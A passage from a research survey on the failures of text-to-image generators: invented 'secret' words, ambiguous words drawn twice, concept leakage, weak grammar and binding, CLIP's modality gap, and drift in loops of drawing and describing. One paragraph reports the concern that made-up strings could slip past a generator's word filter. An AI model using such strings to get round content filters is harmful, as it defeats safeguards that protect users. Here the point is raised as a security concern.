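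Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, could not reproduce much of this. Sankaran (2022) reported in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests* that when Hilton added "3d render" to the insect string, he got sea-related things instead of insects. Daras and Dimakis had also asked for two whales talking about food, and the lettering in that picture had produced seafood when used as a prompt. According to IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language researcher claims*, Hilton ran the whale prompt himself and got "Evve waeles", which he took for nonsense or a corruption of "whales". Daras answered with a new example, "tiboer", which came from a prompt about soccer and produced sports in about four pictures out of ten. He also acknowledged, in HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own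 Secret Language*, that the strings worked in easy prompts but not in hard ones. He considered even occasional success a security problem, because a filter that looks for forbidden words would miss an invented one.

Hilton agreed that the bird string gave birds every time, so at least one meaningless string reliably produced a particular subject. The garbled lettering in a picture is much less likely to carry a meaning related to the caption. In a Twitter thread, Bach (2022) accepted the bird effect but called its connection to the lettering spurious, because DALL-E 2 drew different "secret words" every time. Hilton's run of the whale prompt supports Bach's view.

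"Apoploe vesrreaitais" may produce birds because of its fragments. Text encoders like the one in DALL-E 2 split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces, and Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, pointed out that the string shares its opening pieces with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. He also invented "uccoisegeljaros" from parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL-E 2 drew birds for it. This shows that fragments can carry meaning, though not that they explain "Apoploe vesrreaitais". *Do AI systems really have their own secret language*, in The Conversation, suggests that fragments are only part of the answer, and notes that DALL-E 2 always draws something because it can't reject a meaningless prompt.

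The effect of a made-up word also depends on the generator. Millière's "farpapmaripterling", made from words for butterfly, produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini. The two systems have different architectures and training data, and may split words differently. Someone who knew how CLIP splits words could have predicted that some gibberish would produce consistent pictures, but probably not which strings or how many.

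### One word drawn twice

In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on words with more than one meaning. A reader of "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" takes the bat to be either the animal or the wooden club, but DALL-E 2 drew both in 11 of 12 pictures. Across 17 such prompts, with 12 pictures each, both meanings appeared in about 80% of the pictures. The share ranged from half for "a person with metal nails" to all for "a fan at a hot sports event".

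The researchers picked prompts that brought out the fault, so 80% is not the rate for ordinary prompts. Of their 17 ambiguous words, only "bass" and "date" produced both meanings when used alone. The others needed a context that suggested the less common meaning while leaving the usual one possible. The fault rarely occurred when the prompt was explicit. For example, "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produced only the animal.

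They also found that a word could change an object it didn't describe, which they called concept leakage. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish in all 12 pictures. To check that DALL-E 2 didn't favour golden fish anyway, they ran "a fish and an ingot", and none of the 12 fish was golden. Across six such pairs of prompts, the leaked property appeared in 97.2% of the test pictures and 15.2% of the controls. In ten other pairs, the leak came from an object rather than an adjective. For example, "a seal is opening a letter" produced sealed letters in 10 of 12 pictures, against 1 of 12 for "a large water mammal is opening a letter". Across those ten pairs, the leaked property appeared in 92.5% of the test pictures and 6.6% of the controls.

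Some of the controls are weaker than others. "A zebra and a street" produced pedestrian crossings in 10 of 12 pictures, and the control, "a zebra and a gravel street", produced none. But gravel streets rarely have crossings anyway. A better control would have kept the ordinary street and changed the animal.

Leakage also occurred when the prompt left out the ambiguous word. Given "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", which describes a crane, DALL-E 2 drew construction cranes beside the bird. It didn't do this for "a bird and a construction site". The researchers took this as a sign that the system turns words into concepts before drawing them.

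In a brief trial, DALL-E mini drew only the common meaning of each ambiguous word. Stable Diffusion showed the faults less often than DALL-E 2, partly because it often failed to follow the prompt at all. Rassin and colleagues suggested that the weaker generators looked better on this test because they picked up less of the prompt. If so, improving a generator's ability to follow prompts could have made these faults more common.

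### Relations and grammar

Marcus and Davis had already noticed in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022) that a property named in the prompt usually appeared somewhere in the picture, though not always on the right object. Conwell and Ullman ran a larger and more systematic test of relations between objects in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022). They chose eight physical relations, such as "in" and "under", and seven that involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation they drew five pairs at random from a list of 12 objects and agents, with some restrictions, such as requiring a box or a bowl for "in". They kept the first 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all, and asked 169 people to select the ones that matched the prompt.

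On average, people accepted a picture 22.2% of the time. The rate was 28.4% for relations with an agent and 16.9% for physical ones, and no relation scored significantly above 50%. Because most of the pairs were random, the estimate is fairer than one from prompts chosen to fail, but it includes many scenes that nobody would normally ask for.

The averages also hide large differences between prompts that use the same relation. People accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". If DALL-E 2 had learned what touching is, the two scores should have been closer. Conwell and Ullman suspected that the training data contained many pictures of children with bowls, so a picture of the two together would often show touching anyway. They were also cautious about the better scores because the raters saw the prompt, and someone who has just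 read "a robot helping a robot" may accept an ambiguous picture as helping.

Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested how well DALL-E 2 handles grammar. They wrote five sets of prompts for each of eight constructions and scored the first pictures the system returned, usually four per prompt. The averages below come from their scores for the individual sets.

| Construction | Example | Average score |
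|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous structure | The man saw the lion with the binoculars | 50% |
| Comparison | The bowl has more cucumbers than strawberries | 45% |
| "Him" or "himself" | The man paints a picture of himself | 40% |
| Word order | The man is chasing the dog | 33% |
| Negation | A tall woman without a handbag | 25% |
| Omitted words | The man drinks water and the woman orange juice | 25% |
| Coordination | The boy wears a red hat and the girl wears a blue tie | 20% |
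| Passive | The plate was broken by the woman | 5% |

The passive score seems too low. Leivada and colleagues marked as wrong every picture of a broken plate without a woman in it, but a broken plate is a reasonable picture of "the plate was broken by the woman". The word-order score may be too high. One set combined "the man is watering the plant" with "the plant is watering the man", and it scored 50% because all the pictures for the ordinary sentence were right. A system that ignored word order and always drew the likelier scene would get the same score.

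Leivada and colleagues concluded that the failures reflect a basic difference between such systems and human language, rather than details of the implementation. They tested only one system, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Later generators offer a better test, and they have improved a great deal while still using neural networks.

### The same kinds of prompt on later systems

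In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Conwell and Ullman's prompts to DALL-E 3. Agreement rose for every relation, and for "in", "on" and "near" it went from below 40% to above 80%. The comparison isn't exact, because DALL-E 3's content policy forced the team to reword 25 of the 75 prompts.

The researchers then swapped the objects in 30 prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Scores fell significantly overall, with large drops for "chasing", "in" and "on" and almost none for "near" and "touching", where the order doesn't affect the meaning. Most prompts with two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder", also scored low. The researchers blamed the low scores on the rarity of the scenes in the training data. They had GPT-3 estimate how likely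 each sentence was, but the correlation with the scores was only 0.09, so rarity as measured this way explains very little.

By 2025, newer generators made few mistakes on short prompts. GenEval, a popular test from 2023, has 553 prompts that ask for one or two objects with a colour, a position or a count of up to four. One of its six categories tests whether a generator puts the right colours on two objects, which DALL-E 2 famously failed to do with cubes. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judged 96.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures correct when a language model had expanded the prompts.

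Their replacement test has 800 prompts, each with three to ten parts. A part is one object, property, count or relation, so "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. The table gives human judgments for prompts used as written. The last column, which isn't from their paper, estimates what share of whole prompts would succeed if every part had the average success rate, p, and the mistakes were independent. It is the average of pⁿ over the eight prompt lengths from n = 3 to n = 10.

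| Generator | Old GenEval | Parts right, GenEval 2 | Whole prompts right, GenEval 2 | Estimate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 33.7% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1% | 67.0% | 15.3% | 11% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 82.0% | 26.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 84.4% | 31.0% | 36% |

With expanded prompts, Qwen-Image had the best result, at 35.8%. The generators were good at drawing the right objects and fairly good at giving them the right properties, but worse at counting, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing". In many of the property errors, the generator attached a property to the wrong object.

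*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, holds that performance on combined demands falls below the product of the separate success rates, a sign of interference. The totals in the table give this little support. Whole-prompt success is close to the estimate for all four generators, and people judged only half of the prompts, so gaps of four or five points could be due to chance. But Kamath and colleagues measured the success rate for each part within the long prompts. If a purple flamingo is harder to draw when five croissants are also required, the flamingo's measured rate is already lower, and multiplying the rates can't reveal the drop. To detect such interference, researchers would also have to test each part in a short prompt.

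*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is a harder test for the newest systems. Its 801 prompts make demands that a program can check, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. Google's Nano Banana Pro met every demand in 23.9% of the scored tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9%. The prompts are deliberately hard, so these scores don't represent ordinary use. Systems of the same generation can score much higher on other tests. Hu and colleagues cite a score of 74.6% for GPT-Image-2 on GenExam, which has prompts from subjects such as history and biology.

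When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The improvement was largest for prompts that require a calculation (from 6.5% to 55.8%), because the language model can do the calculation, such as working out the dice, and put the answer in the prompt. On spatial and three-dimensional prompts, however, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Another rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, gave almost no overall improvement with the same generator.

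GPT-6 Astra scored higher still, at 40.5%. It used no image generator and instead wrote a program to draw each picture. A program can draw an exact number of dice, but an automatic judge rated these pictures as less attractive than those of the best image generators.

### Negation and leakage today

DALL-E 2 drew a handbag in all four pictures of "a tall woman without a handbag", and negation is still a problem. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested six generators with pairs of prompts, one that asks for something and one that excludes it. Three automatic recognisers gave each picture a score from 0 to 1 for the presence of the thing in question, and the team took the median. Their index is

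R⁺ − R⁻

where R⁺ is the score when the prompt asks for the thing and R⁻ the score when the prompt excludes it. Perfect obedience gives 1, and a generator that ignores the negation gives 0. Three open generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, scored below 0.04 on about 152,000 pairs. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09 on much smaller samples.

The 4% and 9% are not success rates for negation, because the recognisers were often unsure even when the prompt asked for the thing. R⁺ averaged only about 0.64, which limits how high the index can go. The separate categories are easier to interpret. In 8–19% of pairs, depending on the generator, the excluded thing was clearly present in both pictures, and in another 9–25% the negation weakened it only partly. Most of the other pairs were too unclear to classify. Almost no pairs showed the thing only in the picture whose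 prompt excluded it. Nine people checked 420 pairs, and their judgements supported both the frequent failures and the absence of such reversals. OpenAI and Google have since released newer image models, which may do better.

Leakage has not disappeared either, at least from open generators. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) proposes a fix for properties that leak between objects and for objects that fuse together, and tests it on two generators, including Sana. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) lists missing objects, properties attached to the wrong objects, unreliable counting and incorrect spatial relations as faults of even strong generators.

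Less is known about double meanings and invented words. GenEval 2, GenOlympiad and the negation test have no category for either, so high scores on them wouldn't show that a generator draws only one meaning of a word like "bat". The original search for hidden words relied on garbled lettering, so it would probably be harder to repeat on newer systems, which spell much better.

### Limits of the method

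Prompt tests can identify the word that triggers a fault but not the stage that causes it. A fault in DALL-E 2's text encoder, prior or decoder would have produced the same picture of the sealed letter, and Rassin and colleagues left the question of which was responsible to later work. Prompt rewriting is another possible cause. To exclude GPT-4's revisions, Fu and colleagues resubmitted their prompts to DALL-E 3 until the final version was identical to the original. Their scores therefore leave out the effects of rewriting, which many users' prompts go through.

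Scores from a few pictures can depend heavily on chance. A generator that gets a prompt right half the time will still fail on all four of four pictures about 6% of the time, so a score of 0% from four pictures is weak evidence that it can't draw the scene. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate of 78%. Making more pictures per prompt doesn't make up for having too few prompts. Conwell and Ullman had 1,350 pictures but only five prompts for each relation, and the scores for two "touching" prompts differed by 76 percentage points.

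Larger tests need automatic judges, which become outdated. The original GenEval judge was within about three points of human scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image up to 17.7 points too low. The judge relies on an object detector trained on older photographs, and newer generators draw things in ways the detector doesn't recognise. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that this judge had failed, and GPT-5.5 found 190 of them correct. The GenEval 2 judge scores Gemini too high, giving it 44.6 where people gave 31.0. NVIDIA's score of 52.56 on GenEval 2 probably comes from the same judge, so it can't be compared directly with the human scores in the table.

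A closed system can also change between tests, a problem that bigger samples can't solve. The company can retrain a stage, change the rewriting instructions or add a filter without telling anyone, so a later test under the same product name may be of a different pipeline. GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, also kept changing while researchers relied on it, so Kamath and colleagues recommend open models as judges. Conwell and Ullman published their pictures, as did Rassin and colleagues, so others can still check the original judgments. But if someone reruns the same prompts and gets different results, an outsider can't be sure whether the first finding was chance or the company had changed the system.

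## Measurements that trace an error to a stage

Researchers who can run a pipeline's stages separately can investigate an error by inspecting what passes between them, which prompting alone does not allow. Attribute binding, or attaching the right property to the right object, is a good test case. When DALL-E 2 puts colours on the wrong cubes, the prior may have produced an embedding of the wrong scene, the CLIP embedding may not record which colour goes where, or the decoder may have rendered a good embedding incorrectly.

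### Decoding real pictures

Ramesh and colleagues used a reconstruction test to narrow down which stage caused the errors. They left out the prior and gave the decoder the CLIP embeddings of existing pictures, and the decoder still mixed up colours. In one published example, it also did not reliably reproduce the relative sizes of two objects.

In ordinary use the prior supplies the embedding, so a wrong picture doesn't show whether the prior or a later stage caused the error. In the reconstruction test the embedding comes from a real picture with the right colours, so any mix-up must arise when CLIP encodes that picture or when the decoder generates a new one from the embedding. If the reconstructions had been correct, the prior would have been the most likely cause.

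The prior could still add errors. To measure its share, a researcher would have to reconstruct a set of scenes and also generate the same scenes from captions. If 30% of the reconstructions and 50% of the pictures made from captions had the wrong colours, for instance, the prior would account for roughly the extra 20 points. Ramesh and colleagues showed a few difficult examples and gave no error rates.

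They suspected the embedding because CLIP does not explicitly bind properties to objects. But the test can't show whether the embedding lacks the information, as in the one-bit example of the two cubes, or contains it in a form the decoder doesn't use. Later experiments on CLIP make the second possibility more plausible than it seemed in 2022.

### Binding inside CLIP

CLIP often behaves as if a caption were a bag of words, with no order or structure. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested the image encoder and the text encoder together and separately to find out where the structure is lost.

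In the joint test, CLIP had to choose between a picture's correct caption and one with the properties swapped, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for a red cube and a blue sphere. Random guessing scores 50%. For the separate tests, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding. Each probe classified the colour or other property of one kind of object, in test scenes whose pairings of object and property were absent from its training data. Random guessing scores 12% on two of the datasets and 25% on PUG:SPAR.

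| Synthetic pictures | Matching by CLIP | Probe on image embedding | Probe on text embedding | Matching after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomised) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

Each encoder records which property belongs to which object, but comparing their outputs loses this information. The last column shows the effect of multiplying every text embedding by one matrix. The team trained this matrix on correct and swapped captions and left CLIP unchanged.

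For example, suppose an image embedding is (s, b, 0) and a text embedding is (s, 0, c), where s stands for the colours and objects present, and b and c are +1 for "red cube on blue" and −1 for "blue cube on red". Each embedding contains the arrangement, but their dot product is s² whether or not the arrangements agree. Applying a matrix that moves c to the second position of the text embedding changes the dot product to s² + bc, which is higher when the arrangements agree.

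Real embeddings are less regular, but the probes' weights show the same kind of mismatch. The cosine similarity between the image and text probes' weights was 0.09–0.20, and the matrix raised it to 0.65–0.78.

The matching failure is therefore a property of the interface between the encoders. The pair can fail even when both encoders hold the necessary information, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem. Under the working test of emergence, a forecaster with only the probe results would have expected CLIP to match colours to objects correctly, but trying a few swapped captions would have shown that it does not.

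Probes can overstate how well an embedding links properties to objects, which is called binding. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a pair of encoders to recognise properties without linking them to objects, and probes still scored 66% on the pair's image embeddings and 85% on its text embeddings. CLIP did better than this control, but comparing its scores with guessing exaggerates how much binding it had learned. Probe accuracy on image embeddings also fell from about 90% in scenes with two objects to about 60% in scenes with many, while accuracy on text embeddings stayed above 80%.

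A visual search test gave further evidence that image embeddings contain binding, meaning information about which colour belongs to which shape. Every picture showed many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. Because red objects and spheres were already present, a list of colours and shapes would hardly change when the red sphere was added. A linear classifier still detected it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own comparison of images with captions did no better than chance.

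### Why the encoders disagree

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that the embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of two parts, one for each object. When they subtracted the part for one object and added the part for another, the result behaved like the embedding of the edited scene.

They then tested whether probes depend on these parts. Subtracting the average contributions of the separate colours and shapes from CLIP's image embeddings cut the probes' accuracy on those properties from 94% to 5%, but the probes still identified whole objects 85% of the time. Subtracting the object parts destroyed both abilities. This is stronger evidence than a probe score alone, because it shows what happens when the supposed source of the information is removed.

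However, the part for "red cube" doesn't follow simply from the parts for "red" and "cube". The team trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations left out of training. With enough training data, the predicted embeddings had the right separate properties more than 80% of the time, but the predicted image embeddings had the right objects no more than 20% of the time. If each encoder has an irregular code for every combination, the two encoders' codes are unlikely to match for combinations that were rare in training. Koishigarina and colleagues did not set out to test their matrix on new combinations, so it may not correct those mismatches.

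The design doesn't make this failure inevitable. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes, and the encoders recognised unseen combinations almost perfectly when the training data was varied enough. With 125,000 possible objects, performance jumped from below chance to near perfect when the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. In these main experiments, both encoders received lists of symbols rather than pictures and sentences, so the task was much easier than CLIP's.

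CLIP's training gives it hardly any reason to solve the problem. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, analysed a simplified task with one correct and one wrong caption. If the correct caption scores higher by a margin m, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−m))

Most wrong captions contain different words, so a model that ignores word order can still reject them. It fails only when the wrong caption has the same words in another order. Then m = 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If such captions appear in one comparison in 10,000, perfect binding lowers the average loss by at most about 0.00007. Lo proved a general version of this bound and showed that binding everything backwards would also raise the average loss very little.

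Lo also ruled out the size of the embedding as the obstacle, because an ideal pair of encoders could bind k objects using only 2k numbers. He then found that in the text encoders of 18 existing models, the distance between a caption and its swapped version was only 25–35% of the maximum possible while keeping both close to a neutral list of the same words. The model with the highest percentage had trained on swapped captions.

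### What this means for DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2's decoder receives an image embedding, so a mismatch between text and image embeddings can't by itself explain the bad reconstructions. If DALL-E 2's CLIP resembles the public versions, its image embeddings probably contain information about binding, at least for simple scenes, and the decoder doesn't fully use it.

One possible reason is that information about binding makes up a small part of the embedding. In Uselis and colleagues' experiments on synthetic animals, separate properties explained 71% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, and whole objects explained 84%. A decoder could learn to draw the right objects and colours from the larger part and still be unreliable about which colour belongs to which object. Nobody has tested this explanation on DALL-E 2, and real photographs may contain less information about binding than the synthetic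 scenes did.

The mismatch does affect the choice between the prior's two candidate embeddings, because the system compares them with the caption's text embedding. Judging by the public CLIP's scores, if only one candidate encodes the colours on the right cubes, the system would choose it only slightly more often than by chance.

### The modality gap

CLIP embeds pictures and captions in separate regions, even though it is trained to put matching pairs close together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP, which scales every embedding to length 1, and found a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

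This distance limits how similar even matching pairs can be. If x and y are the embeddings of a picture and its caption, then

E‖x − y‖² ≥ ‖E x − E y‖² = 0.82² ≈ 0.67

For embeddings x and y of length 1, ‖x − y‖² equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The average similarity of matching pairs is therefore at most 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66, compared with 1 for identical embeddings.

Part of the gap exists before any training. An untrained neural network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and its random starting weights determine where the cone lies, so two encoders start with their embeddings in different places. Training preserves the separation. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together, the contrastive loss rose. They also trained two small versions from scratch, and the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one and from almost zero to 0.75 in the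 other.

Researchers still disagree about the main cause of the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap appears even in an idealised setting without several of the suspected causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including too little training and captions that contain less information than their pictures. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), models like CLIP often still have a pronounced gap.

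The gap helps explain why DALL-E 2 needs a prior, and why its pictures got worse when Ramesh and colleagues gave the decoder text embeddings instead of the prior's output. Shifting all text embeddings by a constant would move them to roughly the right region, but each caption would still have only one embedding, while the prior can produce many. A shift also wouldn't convert the text encoder's code for binding into the image encoder's, because the two codes lie in different directions.

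The same reasoning suggests a limit on editing pictures with text. Changing "winter" to "fall" may work because subtracting one text embedding from the other cancels the gap. Changing "red cube on blue" to "blue cube on red" would probably work less well, because those captions differ only in binding, meaning which colour goes with which cube. The published edits change a picture's subject or style, so they don't test this.

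Closing the modality gap doesn't always improve performance. Liang and colleagues found that models did slightly better on some classification tasks with a larger gap and on others with a smaller one. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that narrowing the gap after training can make a model perform worse.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

In a typographic attack, writing on an object changes how a model classifies it. One example is the apple that CLIP labelled "iPod" but the decoder still drew as an apple. The attack's strength depends on the word. CLIP gave the label "apple" a probability of 100% when the apple had no writing on it, and 94.33% when it had the word "pizza" on it.

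The near certainty of the "iPod" label rests on a small difference in similarity. CLIP turns similarities into probabilities with the same scaled exponentials as in its training loss. The ratio of 99.98% to 0.02% is about 5,000. In the public CLIP the scale is 100, so the two similarities would differ by

ln(5000) / 100 ≈ 0.085

If the CLIP in DALL-E 2 has a similar scale, the writing only had to make the embedding slightly more similar to "iPod" than to "Granny Smith", so the embedding could still have contained most of the information about the apple.

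A developer who judged the image encoder only by its labels would have wrongly expected DALL-E 2's decoder to draw iPods from this picture, although the same test would have been accurate for a later stage that sorted pictures by label. With binding, a test can instead miss a problem, because a probe reads the colours correctly from embeddings that may still lead a decoder to make mistakes. As with autoencoders, a test of an encoder needs to use its output much as the next stage will.

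### Pictures of intermediate states

A diffusion model can also serve as a display for what happens inside another stage. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, stopped a text encoder after each of several layers and gave the unfinished vectors to the image generator. In symbols, the picture for layer l is

I = Diff( ln( h^l ) )

where h^l stands for the vectors after that layer, ln for the normalisation that the encoder normally applies at the end, and Diff for the diffusion model. The method needs no extra training, so there is no probe that could learn the answer by itself.

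The team studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP text encoder, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5. In DeepFloyd, pictures of single objects became correct between layers 4 and 16, coloured objects between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only between layers 20 and 24. The early layers often produced the right objects and colours in the wrong combinations.

The colours in finished pictures went wrong in different ways. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", each object had the right colour at some layer, but the two were never both right in the same picture. Some prompts for two coloured objects failed at least three times out of four. In 40% of these cases for DeepFloyd and 70% for Stable Diffusion, at least one object never had its requested colour at any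 earlier layer. Stable Diffusion's higher share fits CLIP's weakness with binding, although the two systems also differ in many other ways.

For simpler prompts, about 80% of the failures had a correct picture at an earlier layer. Chance could produce much of that figure, so it doesn't show that later layers often spoil a good result. With DeepFloyd, the team checked six layers before the final one. If each had an independent 20% chance of giving a correct picture, at least one would do so 74% of the time. The diffusion model was also never trained on unfinished vectors, so a bad picture from an early layer may only mean that the model can't use that layer's vectors.

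Attention maps show which words a denoiser draws on at each position in the picture. For position p and word w, the weight is

exp( q_p · k_w / √d ) / Σ_v exp( q_p · k_v / √d )

Here q_p is a vector computed from the picture, k_w is a vector computed from the word, and d is their length. The sum runs over all the vectors from the text encoder. Plotting the weights for "red" shows where the denoiser used that word's vector.

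A map that looks right doesn't prove that the colour came from the word. The encoder mixes information between words and also produces vectors for the end of the text and for the padding that fills unused places. *Magnet* (2024) swapped vectors between prompts and found that the end-marker and padding vectors strongly affected the properties of objects in Stable Diffusion. If the wrong colour enters through these vectors, the map for the colour word may not show it.

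### Repairing the text embedding

If changing only the embedding fixes a picture, the fault can at least be corrected at that interface. In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) developed such a repair for generators with CLIP text encoders. It strengthens the vectors of words the generator is likely to neglect, moves each object's vector closer to that of its own property and pushes it away from the others.

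Objects and properties mentioned late in a prompt go missing from the image more often, and the vectors of those words tended to lie closer to the average direction of all CLIP's vectors. Rotating vectors towards the average direction raised the share of missing or wrong items from 27.3% to 35.7%. Rotating them away from it instead lowered the share to 22.3%, while equally large rotations in random directions made almost no difference.

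They also used the attention in the text encoder's first layer to measure how strongly a property and an object are linked. For one of the CLIP encoders, after they corrected for the distance between words, a correct pair such as "brown" and "boat" had more attention than an incorrect pair between 63% and 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The uncorrected figure was 98%, but a property usually stands next to its object, and nearby words get more attention anyway.

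An intervention gave stronger evidence that the first layer matters. Hiding a property word from the other words in that layer raised the failure rate by 58.5 percentage points, compared with only 1 point in a middle layer. Hiding words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer changed the embedding 8.4 times as much but raised the failure rate by only 1.5 points. These results show that information about the property has to reach other words early, but not that the first layer attaches the property to the right object.

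Kamali, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *ODC*, use the finished picture to correct the prompt's embedding. They generate a picture, embed it and the prompt with a vision-language model, and subtract the text embedding t from the image embedding v. They keep only the part of the difference that is perpendicular to the prompt:

(v − t) − [ (v − t) · t / ‖t‖² ] t

The method then finds the words closest to this vector in a list of more than 300,000 words and phrases, adjusts the prompt's embedding to remove them, and generates a second picture.

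The corrected pictures had CLIP scores up to 5.4% higher. On the complex prompts of T2I-CompBench, which tests objects, properties and relations, the method scored 4.5% higher than competing methods. The second result is more relevant to binding, because the public CLIP hardly distinguishes correct captions from swapped ones. If the vision-language model has a modality gap, v − t would be large even for a perfect picture, so part of the measured error may come from that model.

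Fixing a fault by adjusting the embedding doesn't prove that the embedding caused it, because the adjustment might compensate for a denoiser that handles some prompts badly.

### Working without DALL-E 2's weights

OpenAI did not release DALL-E 2's code or models, so outsiders can't run the reconstruction test on the original system. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reports a test on a similar pipeline, in which the decoder reconstructed 12 real images from their embeddings. Objects were in their original positions more often than when the full pipeline worked from captions, but the reconstructions were frequently less coherent. A real embedding therefore isn't always easier to decode than one from the prior.

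Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, used Stable unCLIP, an open system whose decoder also works from CLIP image embeddings. They froze the decoder and used its original noise-prediction loss to retrain the image encoder, so that the embeddings would help the decoder reconstruct pictures. The new encoder was better at telling similar images apart by their visual details. This suggests that the original encoder had discarded details that a decoder could use. However, the test's designers had chosen pairs of images that the original CLIP confused, so almost any change to the encoder might have helped.

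Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, used another open generator, Kandinsky 2.2, to draw the contributions of individual parts of its CLIP image encoder. To check the drawings, they added a flower to photographs, then switched off the parts whose drawings showed a flower. The embeddings moved back towards those of the original photographs. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts worked less well. They warn that the decoder can add details, so a drawing may show something that the encoder never represented.

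These open systems have their own encoders, decoders and training data, so their faults may have different causes from DALL-E 2's. Researchers can describe a binding error in a newer closed generator, but they can only guess which stage produced it unless the company runs the reconstruction test itself or gives outsiders access to the interfaces.

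## Experiments in which models feed each other in a loop

In one kind of loop, an image generator draws a picture from a prompt, a second model describes the picture, and the description becomes the next prompt. Outside researchers can inspect every picture and description, even when the models are closed. Repeating the loop can also enlarge errors that are too small to notice in a single pass.

### A hundred rounds of drawing and describing

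In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) built a loop from Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. They instructed LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" using at most 50 words. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

To get starting prompts that differed as much as possible, the team had a language model write scenes of up to 30 words, then spent 2,000 search steps replacing the least unusual ones. They ran each of the resulting 100 prompts at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs. The temperature controls how much chance affects LLaVA's choice of words.

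To measure drift, they turned each description into an embedding of 384 numbers with a sentence encoder and computed the cosine distance between embeddings u and v:

d(u, v) = 1 − u·v / ( ‖u‖ ‖v‖ )

The distance is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for embeddings at right angles.

One run began with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit in front of newsprint. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, and the last ones showed a luxurious room decorated in red.

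The descriptions' average distance from the starting prompt rose quickly and then levelled off, at about 0.85 for low temperatures and 0.87 for high ones. The starting prompts were about 0.90 apart on average, so a final description was hardly closer to its own starting prompt than an unrelated prompt was. This comparison is rough, because LLaVA's descriptions differ in style from the prompts. The descriptions also kept changing, and after about 20 rounds the distance between one description and the next settled at around 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones.

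### How similar the endings were

Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions with k-means, a method that divides points into k groups and places the groups' centres so as to minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²

where c(xᵢ) is the centre nearest to point xᵢ. They chose k by the elbow method, which stops adding groups when another one no longer reduces the total much. This gave 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city scenes at night, and sports. The team called the results "visual elevator music".

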